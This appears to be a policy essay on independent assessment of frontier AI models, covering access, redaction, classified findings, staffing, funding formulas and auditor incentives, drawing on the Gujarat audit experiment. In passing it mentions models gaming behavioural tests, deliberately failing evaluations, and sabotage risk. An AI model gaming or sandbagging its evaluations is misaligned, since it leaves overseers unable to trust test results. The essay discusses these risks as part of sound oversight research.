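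Some assessors have no agreement with the developer and risk losing their accounts or being sued for testing its safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who work in good faith and follow established good practice. A safe harbour gives assessors no access beyond the product on sale, but once it is in law, the developer cannot remove it after an unwelcome result.

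### Protecting secrets during the work

A model's weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and an assessor seldom needs her own copy if she can work on the developer's premises. METR's six-person team with employee-like access to Anthropic works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the auditors are not allowed to read.

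Few people can check the results of an on-site examination. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in response to the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An outsider cannot repeat an examination of documents that never leave the building. Time on site is also short. Semafor reported that in the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, three people had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. AI summaries save time, but an auditor who cannot see the originals cannot tell what the summaries left out.

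Tools such as OpenMined's PySyft are meant to let a model's developer and its evaluator keep secrets from each other. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on such methods. These methods would protect tests that contain hazardous or classified material and stop a developer from training its model on the answers.

Confidential computing, one way to do this, uses features built into some chips to run the model in an encrypted environment. The chip also supplies evidence that the expected model is loaded and that the code is unaltered. Users still have to trust the chip's maker, and the method gives limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware. It is also generally impractical for running the largest models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes of memory.

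Zero-knowledge proofs instead use mathematics to let a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. Producing such proofs used to take many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. A third method is to rerun a sample of the model's work and compare the outputs. This is difficult because the outputs may differ even when the model is the same, since adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics chip can change the result.

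Workshop participants gave a lot of attention to proving which version of a model is running, which looks feasible with current methods. Such proof would help the public tell whether a published evaluation applies to the model they are using. But neither this proof nor a secure test environment ensures that the evaluation itself is good.

Assessors also have to keep some information from their own colleagues. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and they discuss it by codename. This limits the damage from a careless conversation, but a colleague who might have spotted a mistake may never see the draft.

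Non-disclosure agreements create a similar difficulty for readers, because the agreements are usually secret. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. If a report mentions no problem, readers who don't know what the assessor promised to leave out cannot tell whether none exists or the assessor agreed not to disclose it. Developers could publish these agreements with the commercially sensitive parts removed, and would lose little by doing so.

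### Who edits the report

Developers usually want to see a report before the public does, and some kinds of review are harmless. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. In its spring 2026 exercise, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

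The power to remove passages is more serious. In the same exercise, METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high threshold for objecting. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice in the text. METR called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should be told.

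METR's later terms with Anthropic were better. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR did so, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, although METR found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

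An outsider can also check a developer's redactions of its own documents. METR (2026) did this for the five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR largely accepted the labels, though it found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. With a reservation about one redaction, it thought that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. A check like this takes few resources and makes it harder for a company to hide bad news by claiming that it must be kept secret.

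Redaction can change the impression a report gives, even when every published sentence is defensible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said its research had "not yet" accelerated by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public version left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

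Anthropic argues against publishing all the evidence because some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, is uneasy about relying on evaluators' judgement. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could simply verify. When a model does well on behavioural tests, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game them.

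Which side is right depends largely on how mature the field is. Investors can rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing her working papers because they know from accounting and auditing rules roughly what she checked and what the opinion means. Nobody has written comparable rules for assessing loss of control. Two competent assessors could read the same private evidence and disagree, and outsiders would have no way to judge between them. Cotra therefore has the better argument for now, at least about test methods and results that would not help an attacker.

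Evidence about the speed of AI research is a harder case, because the figures that would best inform the public are also the ones competitors most want. Publishing them after a delay might be a reasonable compromise, since commercial secrets lose value quickly in this industry. But even a six-month delay would make the figures much less useful to anyone deciding whether development should slow down.

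### Ratings, private findings and classified details

Some findings are too dangerous to publish. An assessor may discover, for example, that a model can disable a common type of power station controller and so could be used as a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. They expect an AI evaluator to produce such information quickly, and propose three tiers of disclosure.

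The public would get an unclassified rating, which in the power station case might be a grade showing that the model poses a high cyber risk. The developer would receive confidential findings, such as which safeguards failed and under what kind of attack. The details of the capability would be classified, so that only officials and assessors with security clearance could read them.

Each tier has a drawback. A rating without reasons is easy to understand but almost impossible to check, and a company may treat a good one as a general seal of approval. Confidential findings help the developer fix a fault, but customers may keep using the product without knowing about it. Classification can hinder the repair if the engineers who need the details lack clearance. It would also exclude most independent scientists, who might otherwise find errors in the work.

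Nguyen and colleagues want the boundary between the tiers settled before the first classified finding, because national security designations tend to expand when nobody has defined them. They worry that the body could otherwise become an offshoot of the intelligence agencies without those agencies' usual protections. But they also worry that if the body avoids anything sensitive, the United States might first learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary. They propose a small, cleared group within the intelligence community that would share what it knows about threats, so that assessors could design better tests without the government writing them.

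Brundage and colleagues would divide the readers differently, with the public seeing a summary or redacted report and the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, getting the full text. Directors could not then claim later that they were never told, as they could if a confidential finding went only to the developer's safety team. The two schemes could be combined, with the board and the regulator receiving everything except the classified details, and a cleared official at the regulator receiving those too. To keep the classified tier from growing, the rules could require someone outside the assessment to review each classification after a fixed period and release whatever is no longer dangerous.

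## Staffing and funding

Even with good access, an assurance body needs staff with the expertise to use it. To check the claim that a model gives no useful help to someone making a biological weapon, a machine-learning engineer has to run the tests and fine-tune the model. A biologist has to write the questions and judge whether the answers would work in a laboratory, and a statistician has to decide how many novices must take part for a difference between those with and without the model to be meaningful. A security specialist tries to bypass the model's filters and protects the hazardous results. Someone with audit training traces the release decision through the company's records, and a lawyer works out what the statute and the access contract entitle the team to see.

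For *Going pro?*, a 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of AI auditing, model evaluation, standards bodies or the training of auditors. The interviewees considered technical, legal and risk management knowledge essential. They thought it unlikely that one person would have all three in depth, and preferred a team of specialists to a team of generalists. The specialists must be able to explain their work to one another, since an engineer may not know how to turn a legal doctrine into a test. A small organisation may need more specialists than it can afford.

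The study's fifteen interviews are too few to show how common an opinion is, and some interviewees had a stake in the answers. Several suggested that their own organisations were best placed to lead the writing of standards. The study is more useful on what the work involves. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that is even roughly right, evaluators who trained on chatbots have had to learn mostly new methods to evaluate agents.

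### Why they are hard to hire

Few people outside the developers have worked on frontier models, and assurance bodies compete with the developers to hire them. Kahn (2026) writes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that people with both technical and governance expertise often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing.

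Governments find it hard to compete with private-sector pay. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers lower salaries than the private sector, though they think it has recruited very well. An August 2026 AISI job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, puts most of the institute's offers between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary combines an ordinary civil service base with a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395. The employer also pays 28.97 per cent of the base, but none of the allowance, into a pension. At the top level this comes to about £21,600, or 15 per cent of the base and allowance combined.

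These are high salaries for the British civil service. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered between £100,000 and £162,500 to jointly run the organisation, so a senior technical employee could earn more than the director.

Security clearance further limits the pool of candidates. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas, but some jobs require vetting, which usually requires a period of residence in Britain. AISI's careers page gives two years or more for SC, the middle level, while the August advertisement gave five years as the norm. The highest level usually requires ten years. An engineer who has just moved to Britain could therefore join AISI but be unable to work on its most sensitive projects for years.

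Developers can also offer more computing power than most assessors have. AISI is an exception and says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Nonprofits have to buy computing power or accept it as a gift. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credit, nearly what it costs a nonprofit to employ a specialist for a year.

### What the existing bodies have

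AISI had about 200 staff in mid-2026, more than 100 of them technical. It describes itself as the largest government team of its kind in the world. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the following four years, to maintain its current operations. A flat budget makes that difficult, since £60 million would buy about 8.5 per cent less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27 if pay and other costs rose by 3 per cent a year.

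In October 2026 the UK government announced a further £120 million for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If this were spread over three years, it would raise AISI's yearly budget to about £100 million.

CAISI, the American counterpart, is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which planned to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, even the higher figure is little more than a third of AISI's planned £60 million. Smith (2026) reported that in March 2026 CAISI publicly invited AI experts to express interest in working there.

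The finances of one nonprofit give a better idea of what each specialist costs. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025. The think tank develops and promotes auditing and plans some pilot audits, but does not intend to become a large-scale auditor. By its public launch in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of operations.

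Spending $13 million on 14 people over two years comes to about $464,000 per person per year. That has to cover everything the institute spends, including employment taxes, offices, travel and any computing it buys, so the average salary would be lower. At the same rate, the $7.5 million already raised would support all 14 people for about 14 months, or eight people for the full two years.

AISI's planned budget works out at £300,000 per member of staff, or about $390,000 at the assumed exchange rate. This figure and AVERI's are not strictly comparable, since AISI also gives research grants and AVERI does not run a national testing programme. But they are close enough that $400,000 to $500,000 per person-year seems a reasonable planning figure for this kind of work.

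At AVERI's rate, CAISI's $11 million would pay for about 24 people and $28 million for about 60. The $1 million minimum for an AAL-2 audit would pay for about two people for a year. These sums are small next to what developers spend on a new model, and it is probably harder to find the two people than to raise the $1 million.

### Ways round the shortage

AISI's allowance deals with pay, but AISI also had to change how it hired. Companies in this field normally take about a week from application to first day at work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission ensures that government departments hire through fair and open competition, which is slower. British law allows exceptions, and in 2024 AISI asked for help using them.

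The two organisations devised "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of specialists without the usual competition if the jobs and selection method met agreed conditions. Candidates still had to pass technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how AISI used the approvals, raised the limit as it gained confidence, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. This seems a sensible compromise, but these appointments are meant to supply skills for a fixed period, so they are more useful for starting an institution than for offering staff long-term careers.

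Another option is to employ specialists outside the civil service. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage proposes an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects financial auditors. The new body could pay more than the government does and still have public powers, such as fining auditors or withdrawing their accreditation.

A body can also take on temporary staff. Some of the people who work for AISI are on secondment (on loan from another employer), and others are on consulting contracts. A secondment suits a microbiologist who is willing to spend a year on AI but does not want to give up her university post. Fellowships suit people who are still deciding on a career. But temporary staff take what they have learned with them when they leave, and those on loan from a developer return to a company that the body assesses.

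Much of the work can be contracted out. AISI's Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams around the world, an average of about £450,000 each. Few of these researchers would have moved to London to become civil servants. But people with technical knowledge still have to choose the projects and read the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset, and warn against stretching them by turning the institute into a research funder.

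Several bodies could share a pool of experts. The European Union's AI Office has a scientific panel of outside specialists, and Brundage told Kahn that he imagined "dream teams" drawn from an audit firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. A pool is most useful for skills that an assessor needs only occasionally, because no small body can keep a virologist, a nuclear engineer and a specialist in power station controls busy all year. But the same dozen people could end up advising everybody, and assessments that look independent could then all contain the same mistake.

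AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, so an engineer who has learned Inspect in one place can start work in another without much retraining. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like Inspect to become the industry standard, partly because this would lower costs for new firms.

### Turning assurance into a profession

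None of these remedies adds many people to the field. For many more to join, students would have to be able to train in assurance and expect to make a living from it. Groves and colleagues define professionalisation as giving an occupation features such as training, certification, codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices. Medicine and accountancy have all of these, and AI assurance is beginning to develop some.

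BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors, each under its own programme. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a course and certificate in AI governance. Nearly all the people interviewed for *Going pro?* thought some form of certification or accreditation would be useful, but they disagreed about who should provide it. Some also feared that certification or accreditation would not make auditors' methods more consistent or improve their work.

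Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, so that an auditor of recruitment software and an evaluator of AI models' hacking skills would take different examinations. They also want the industry to develop its own ethical norms and governments to support the necessary training. Separate tracks are a good idea because the two jobs have little in common, but for frontier models, examiners would have to rewrite the syllabus almost every year.

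Certificates are also less useful to employers than to customers. AISI does not need one to judge a candidate, because it sets her a take-home task and then questions her about it. An insurer or a hospital choosing between two audit firms cannot test them this way. Groves and colleagues point out that companies have little evidence about the quality of assurance providers. A certificate would help them if examiners had tested the relevant skill, but might mislead them if examiners had tested only vocabulary.

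The British government's 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* aims to professionalise the market and encourage new methods, and includes an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. According to an estimate in the roadmap, British AI assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right interventions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put its present contribution at over £1 billion a year and 12,500 jobs.

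That forecast deserves some scepticism, since it implies enormous growth in about five years and the innovation fund is less than a fifth of AISI's budget for one year. The number of jobs also overstates how many people could assess a frontier model. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies offer AI assurance in Britain, but only about 80 specialise in it. Many of the 12,500 jobs probably involve work such as checking recruitment software for bias or preparing compliance documents. People who do this work well may not know how to tell whether a model is deliberately failing a test.

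In the United States, Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession instead of "a waystation to frontier company employment". They suggest stable careers, rules on conflicts of interest, and scholarships for service, in which the government pays for a student's education in return for some years of work. American intelligence agencies have used such scholarships to cope with the same pay gap. The scheme would take several years to produce its first evaluators, and some would leave for a developer as soon as their service ended. But they would have done several years of public work by then, and those who stayed could train the next group.

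### Who could pay

Assurance bodies can draw on six main sources of funding, and many will combine several. The sources differ in who sets the amount and how easily the funding can stop.

| Source | Who sets the amount | What could end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Government and legislature | A budget cut or a change of government | AISI and CAISI |
| Philanthropy | Donors | New priorities among the donors | AVERI |
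| Fees per assessment | The developer and the assessor, by contract | The developer hires another assessor | Most private auditing |
| Compulsory levy | A law or a regulator | Repeal, or companies leaving the market | The fees that support the American accounting board |
| Pooled industry fund | The contributing companies, by agreement | Companies withdrawing | The proposed AI Assessment Fund |
| Payment in kind | The company that gives it | Expiry or withdrawal of the gift | Free use of models |

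The great advantage of tax funding is that no developer can withhold it, but it also ties the body to political decisions. For example, an October 2025 plan to cut AISI's yearly budget slightly was followed a year later by a large increase. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but such changes make it difficult to plan the hiring of scarce specialists.

Philanthropic funding can arrive faster, and it has supported much of the field so far. AVERI's donors include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and several individuals. Its published list of donors includes no frontier developers, though some current and former employees of frontier companies, none of them executives, have given money. Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of the funding, but this is a fairly weak safeguard, because a donor who gave 45 per cent could still put nearly half of the staff out of work by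 withdrawing.

Donors outside the AI companies can have their own interests too. The AI Underwriting Company, which also supports AVERI, insures AI risks and writes standards. Auditors could check whether its customers comply with those standards, so it would benefit from more auditing. This is no reason for AVERI to refuse the money, but readers of its recommendations should know about the company's interest.

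Income from assessment fees grows automatically with demand, unlike grants or government budgets. Brundage expects that insurers, investors and large business customers may start to require audits. The assessor's income would then depend on how many audits it completed, and he worries about auditors producing many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. A fee also gives the assessor a reason to please the company that pays it. A firm that depends on its next contract for income will find it hard to spend six months developing a test that no client has ordered.

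Payment in kind usually means credits for free use of a developer's models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI such credits. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, twice the £100 million the government is contributing. The laboratory will not assess the two companies, but an assurance body could receive a similar gift.

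Credits for model use cost a developer less than their face value, because running a model costs the developer less than it charges customers. They are useful to an assessor who needs to run a million test questions through a model, but they usually work only on the developer's own models and cannot be used to pay specialists such as virologists. An assessor that builds its methods around free use of one company's models would also find it expensive to continue if the company stopped providing credits.

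### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund, through which developers would pay for assessments without paying the assessors directly. The plan is modelled on the German TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into a system that now inspects cars and medical devices.

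1. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, brings the first members together and provides the initial money, perhaps by enlarging its existing AI Safety Fund.
2. Each company contributes a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05 per cent. Philanthropists can add to the total.
3. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Separate management also reduces the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool their money.
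4. The fund decides who may work as an assessor. Candidates need a record of red-teaming and good internal security, and must use approved methods, which the fund updates as the technology changes.
5. The fund, and not the developer, chooses an assessor for each company and pays it.
6. The assessor gets secure access to the model and a protected channel for reporting interference. Companies that retaliate face sanctions.
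7. After a set period, the fund moves the assessor to a different company.

When Koivula and Tlaie wrote, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so a contribution of 0.05 per cent would have been between $9.5 million and $50 million per company. They compare this with what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The contribution would also cover an AAL-3 audit.

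The fifth step is the most valuable, because it means a developer that dislikes a report cannot hire someone else next time. The second step needs more work. Listed companies publish their capital spending, which makes it a convenient measure, but they would have to separate the part that goes to general-purpose AI. A developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company may have little capital spending, and could pay much less than a rival that trains similar models in its own data centres. Counting all spending on computing, rented or owned, would be fairer.

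The fund would also rise and fall with investment. Koivula and Tlaie see this as an advantage, because money for assessment would keep pace with development. In a downturn, however, the fund's income would shrink just as developers were looking to cut spending on their own safety teams.

Qualified assessors are scarce, so money alone would not be enough to staff the work. If five companies each paid the minimum of $9.5 million, the fund would receive $47.5 million a year. At AVERI's rate, this would pay for about 100 people, roughly as many technical staff as AISI has recruited since 2023 with the help of a special pay scale and its own hiring rules. Rotation makes the shortage a little worse, because each new team has to spend time learning how the company works. The fund would probably have to spend part of its income on training for the first few years.

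Koivula and Tlaie expect insurance and the law to support the system later. Insurers could charge lower premiums to developers that pass a credible assessment, but AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because one failure could affect customers worldwide at once. So they also want laws that make developers clearly liable for harm. Until then, the fund would be voluntary and companies could leave it.

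### Dividing the bill

How much a member's departure harms an assurance body depends on how the members share the cost. In this invented example, a body needs $40 million a year from five developers with combined revenue of $100 billion. They could pay equal shares or pay in proportion to revenue. The last two columns show what the others would have to pay if Developer A, the largest, left and the budget stayed the same.

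| Developer | Revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Equal shares without A | Shares by revenue without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $8 million | $20 million | – | – |
| B | $25 billion | $8 million | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| C | $15 billion | $8 million | $6 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| D | $8 billion | $8 million | $3.2 million | $10 million | $6.4 million |
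| E | $2 billion | $8 million | $0.8 million | $10 million | $1.6 million |

Equal shares are hard on small companies. E would pay 0.4 per cent of its revenue, 25 times A's 0.016 per cent. If shares were proportional to revenue, all five companies would pay 0.04 per cent. This looks fairer, but a company with a dangerous model and no customers yet would pay nothing.

But splitting the budget by revenue makes the body depend on A. If A leaves and nobody else pays more, the budget falls from $40 million to $20 million. At AVERI's cost per person, the body could then employ about 43 people instead of 86. Under equal shares, it would lose only $8 million and could still employ about 69. A threat to leave would matter even if A never carried it out, because the body's staff can work out how many jobs depend on A.

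The other members could make up the difference, but if they split it by revenue, each of their bills would double. B would then pay half of the budget, as A did before, which would give it the same power over the body and a new reason to leave.

A mixed formula reduces the problem. If the members raised half of the budget in equal shares and half by revenue, A would pay $14 million and E $4.4 million. A's departure would then cost the body 35 per cent of its income instead of 50. The body could also build up a reserve of $20 million, which would replace A's full share under a revenue-only formula for one year. That would give it time to look for other money, but hardly enough to replace specialists who had already left for safer jobs. If the levy were compulsory, A could stop paying only by leaving the market or persuading the legislature to change the law, both of which are much harder than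 resigning from a voluntary body.

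## Independence from the developers being assessed

Payment is only one way an assessor can depend on a developer. The developer may also choose the assessor, control its access, offer future jobs or provide support in kind, and the two may share an outlook. These forms of dependence need separate treatment because a safeguard against one often does nothing about the others.

METR's founder, Barnes, has written that METR had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. But METR still needs developers' goodwill for access, which is partly why it left some unflattering claims out of its spring 2026 report. Brundage and colleagues expect similar pressure wherever an assessor needs a developer's cooperation to see the next model.

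Assessors can also have personal ties to developers through their careers. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who hold shares in a developer, often because they used to work there and cannot yet sell, and about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Barnes writes that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for a developer. Many of its staff could therefore presumably earn more by moving to one.

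In-kind support includes computing power and the use of models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement, run and repeat their tests, and continue over time. They studied documents from twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access had partial independence at most. The sample is small, but the distinction between designing tests and controlling the resources for them is useful, because a company can withdraw its credits, whereas an evaluator keeps a grant for as long as it lasts.

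A shared outlook is the hardest tie between an assessor and a developer to detect, because the assessor can hold it sincerely. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) worry that evaluators who work inside frontier companies will adopt those companies' view of what evaluation is for and neglect everyday harms such as unfair screening of job applicants.

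*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers had done 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Such financial ties may be more common than the study found, since it could count only those that evaluators and funders disclose.

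### When honesty pays

Suppose an assessor has found a serious fault and could either report it or write a false report that the developer would prefer. The assessor has a reason to report truthfully when

p × D > r × V

Here p is the chance that somebody detects a false report, and D is what the assessor would then lose in fines, accreditation and other clients. On the right, r is how much an adverse report adds to the chance of losing this client, and V is the value of future work for that client.

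An invented audit firm expects $6 million in profit from future work for Calder, the invented developer. There is a 10 per cent chance that Calder would drop the firm after a favourable report and a 60 per cent chance after an adverse one, so r is 0.5 and reporting the fault costs the firm an average of $3 million. The firm thinks a false report has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, which would cost it $20 million. The expected cost of lying is $1 million, so the firm does better by hiding the fault.

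| Safeguard | What changes | p × D | r × V | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1 million | $3 million | No |
| A third party assigns the assessor | r falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | $1 million | $0.3 million | Yes |
| Ban on selling Calder other services | V falls from $6 million to $3 million | $1 million | $1.5 million | No |
| Inspectors repeat some audits | p rises from 0.05 to 0.2 | $4 million | $3 million | Yes |
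| Heavier penalties | D rises from $20 million to $50 million | $2.5 million | $3 million | No |
| The ban and heavier penalties together | V falls and D rises | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | Yes |

With these numbers, the ban and the heavier penalties each fail alone but work together. Other safeguards affect the same variables. A cooling-off period, during which an assessor may not take a job with Calder, lowers V for the individual. Disclosing funding raises p slightly, because readers know which reports to examine closely. A public majority on the board that chooses assessors helps keep r low. For an unpaid assessor such as METR, V is mainly the value of continued access.

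The model is crude because many people tell the truth even when it harms their own interests, and an assessor under pressure is more likely to choose a milder word than to invent a result. The model also assumes that the assessor knows about the fault, so it cannot describe an honest assessor who missed it for the same reasons the developer did.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. From 1996, heavily polluting plants there had to submit yearly audits by firms that the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

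Under the old rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could withdraw certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently skipped the measurements.

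The sample consisted of all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
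3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the old system near the end of the second year, to measure how honest those audits were. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particulates in smoke, with most readings just below it. The colleges found 59 per cent of the plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80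 per cent.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better recruitment can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system increased the estimated reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

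The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator imposed penalties. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where they found it below 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's contribution. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and without rechecks a plant could bribe the auditor it was given. In the model's terms,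 random assignment reduced r, rechecks raised p, and accuracy pay raised D. The higher fee paid for the measurements, a cost the model leaves out.

In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random throughout the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price for the audit.

### What carries over to AI

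The experiment shows that strict rules can fail if the company under audit still chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat already had certification and compulsory rotation, but rotation does little if the company also picks the next auditor, because a lenient firm can expect work from other companies.

A very low price can also be a sign of poor work. If an AAL-1 audit costs at least $300,000, a firm that offers one for $50,000 is probably skipping much of it. A body that assigns assessors should therefore set a fee that covers a proper assessment.

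Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in the second, all doing much the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on dedicated evaluation of frontier AI safety, in a handful of organisations with different specialities. If only two of these organisations can assess biological risks, random assignment will soon return each to the same developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For AI, a fixed term of perhaps three years would be suitable if the developer could not end it early.

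A deeper problem with rechecks is that honest AI assessors will sometimes disagree, because they have no shared standard. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, and the law set a limit for each. Suppose that 10 out of 100 AI reports are dishonest, and that a second assessor contradicts nine of those and 30 per cent of the 90 honest ones. She will then contradict 36 reports, 27 of them honest. A regulator that punished every contradicted assessor would mostly punish honest people, and assessors might start writing whatever they expected the second assessor to write.

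It is therefore too early to pay AI assessors according to the accuracy of their overall risk judgements. But inspectors can already check whether an assessor tested the version that went on sale, made as many attempts as she reported, and read the records she cites. Fabricated or missing work was a large part of the problem in Gujarat, and inspectors can detect it without agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

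Planted faults could also help. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A cooperative developer could hide a known weakness in a test copy of its monitoring system, so that the inspectors would know the right answer in advance.

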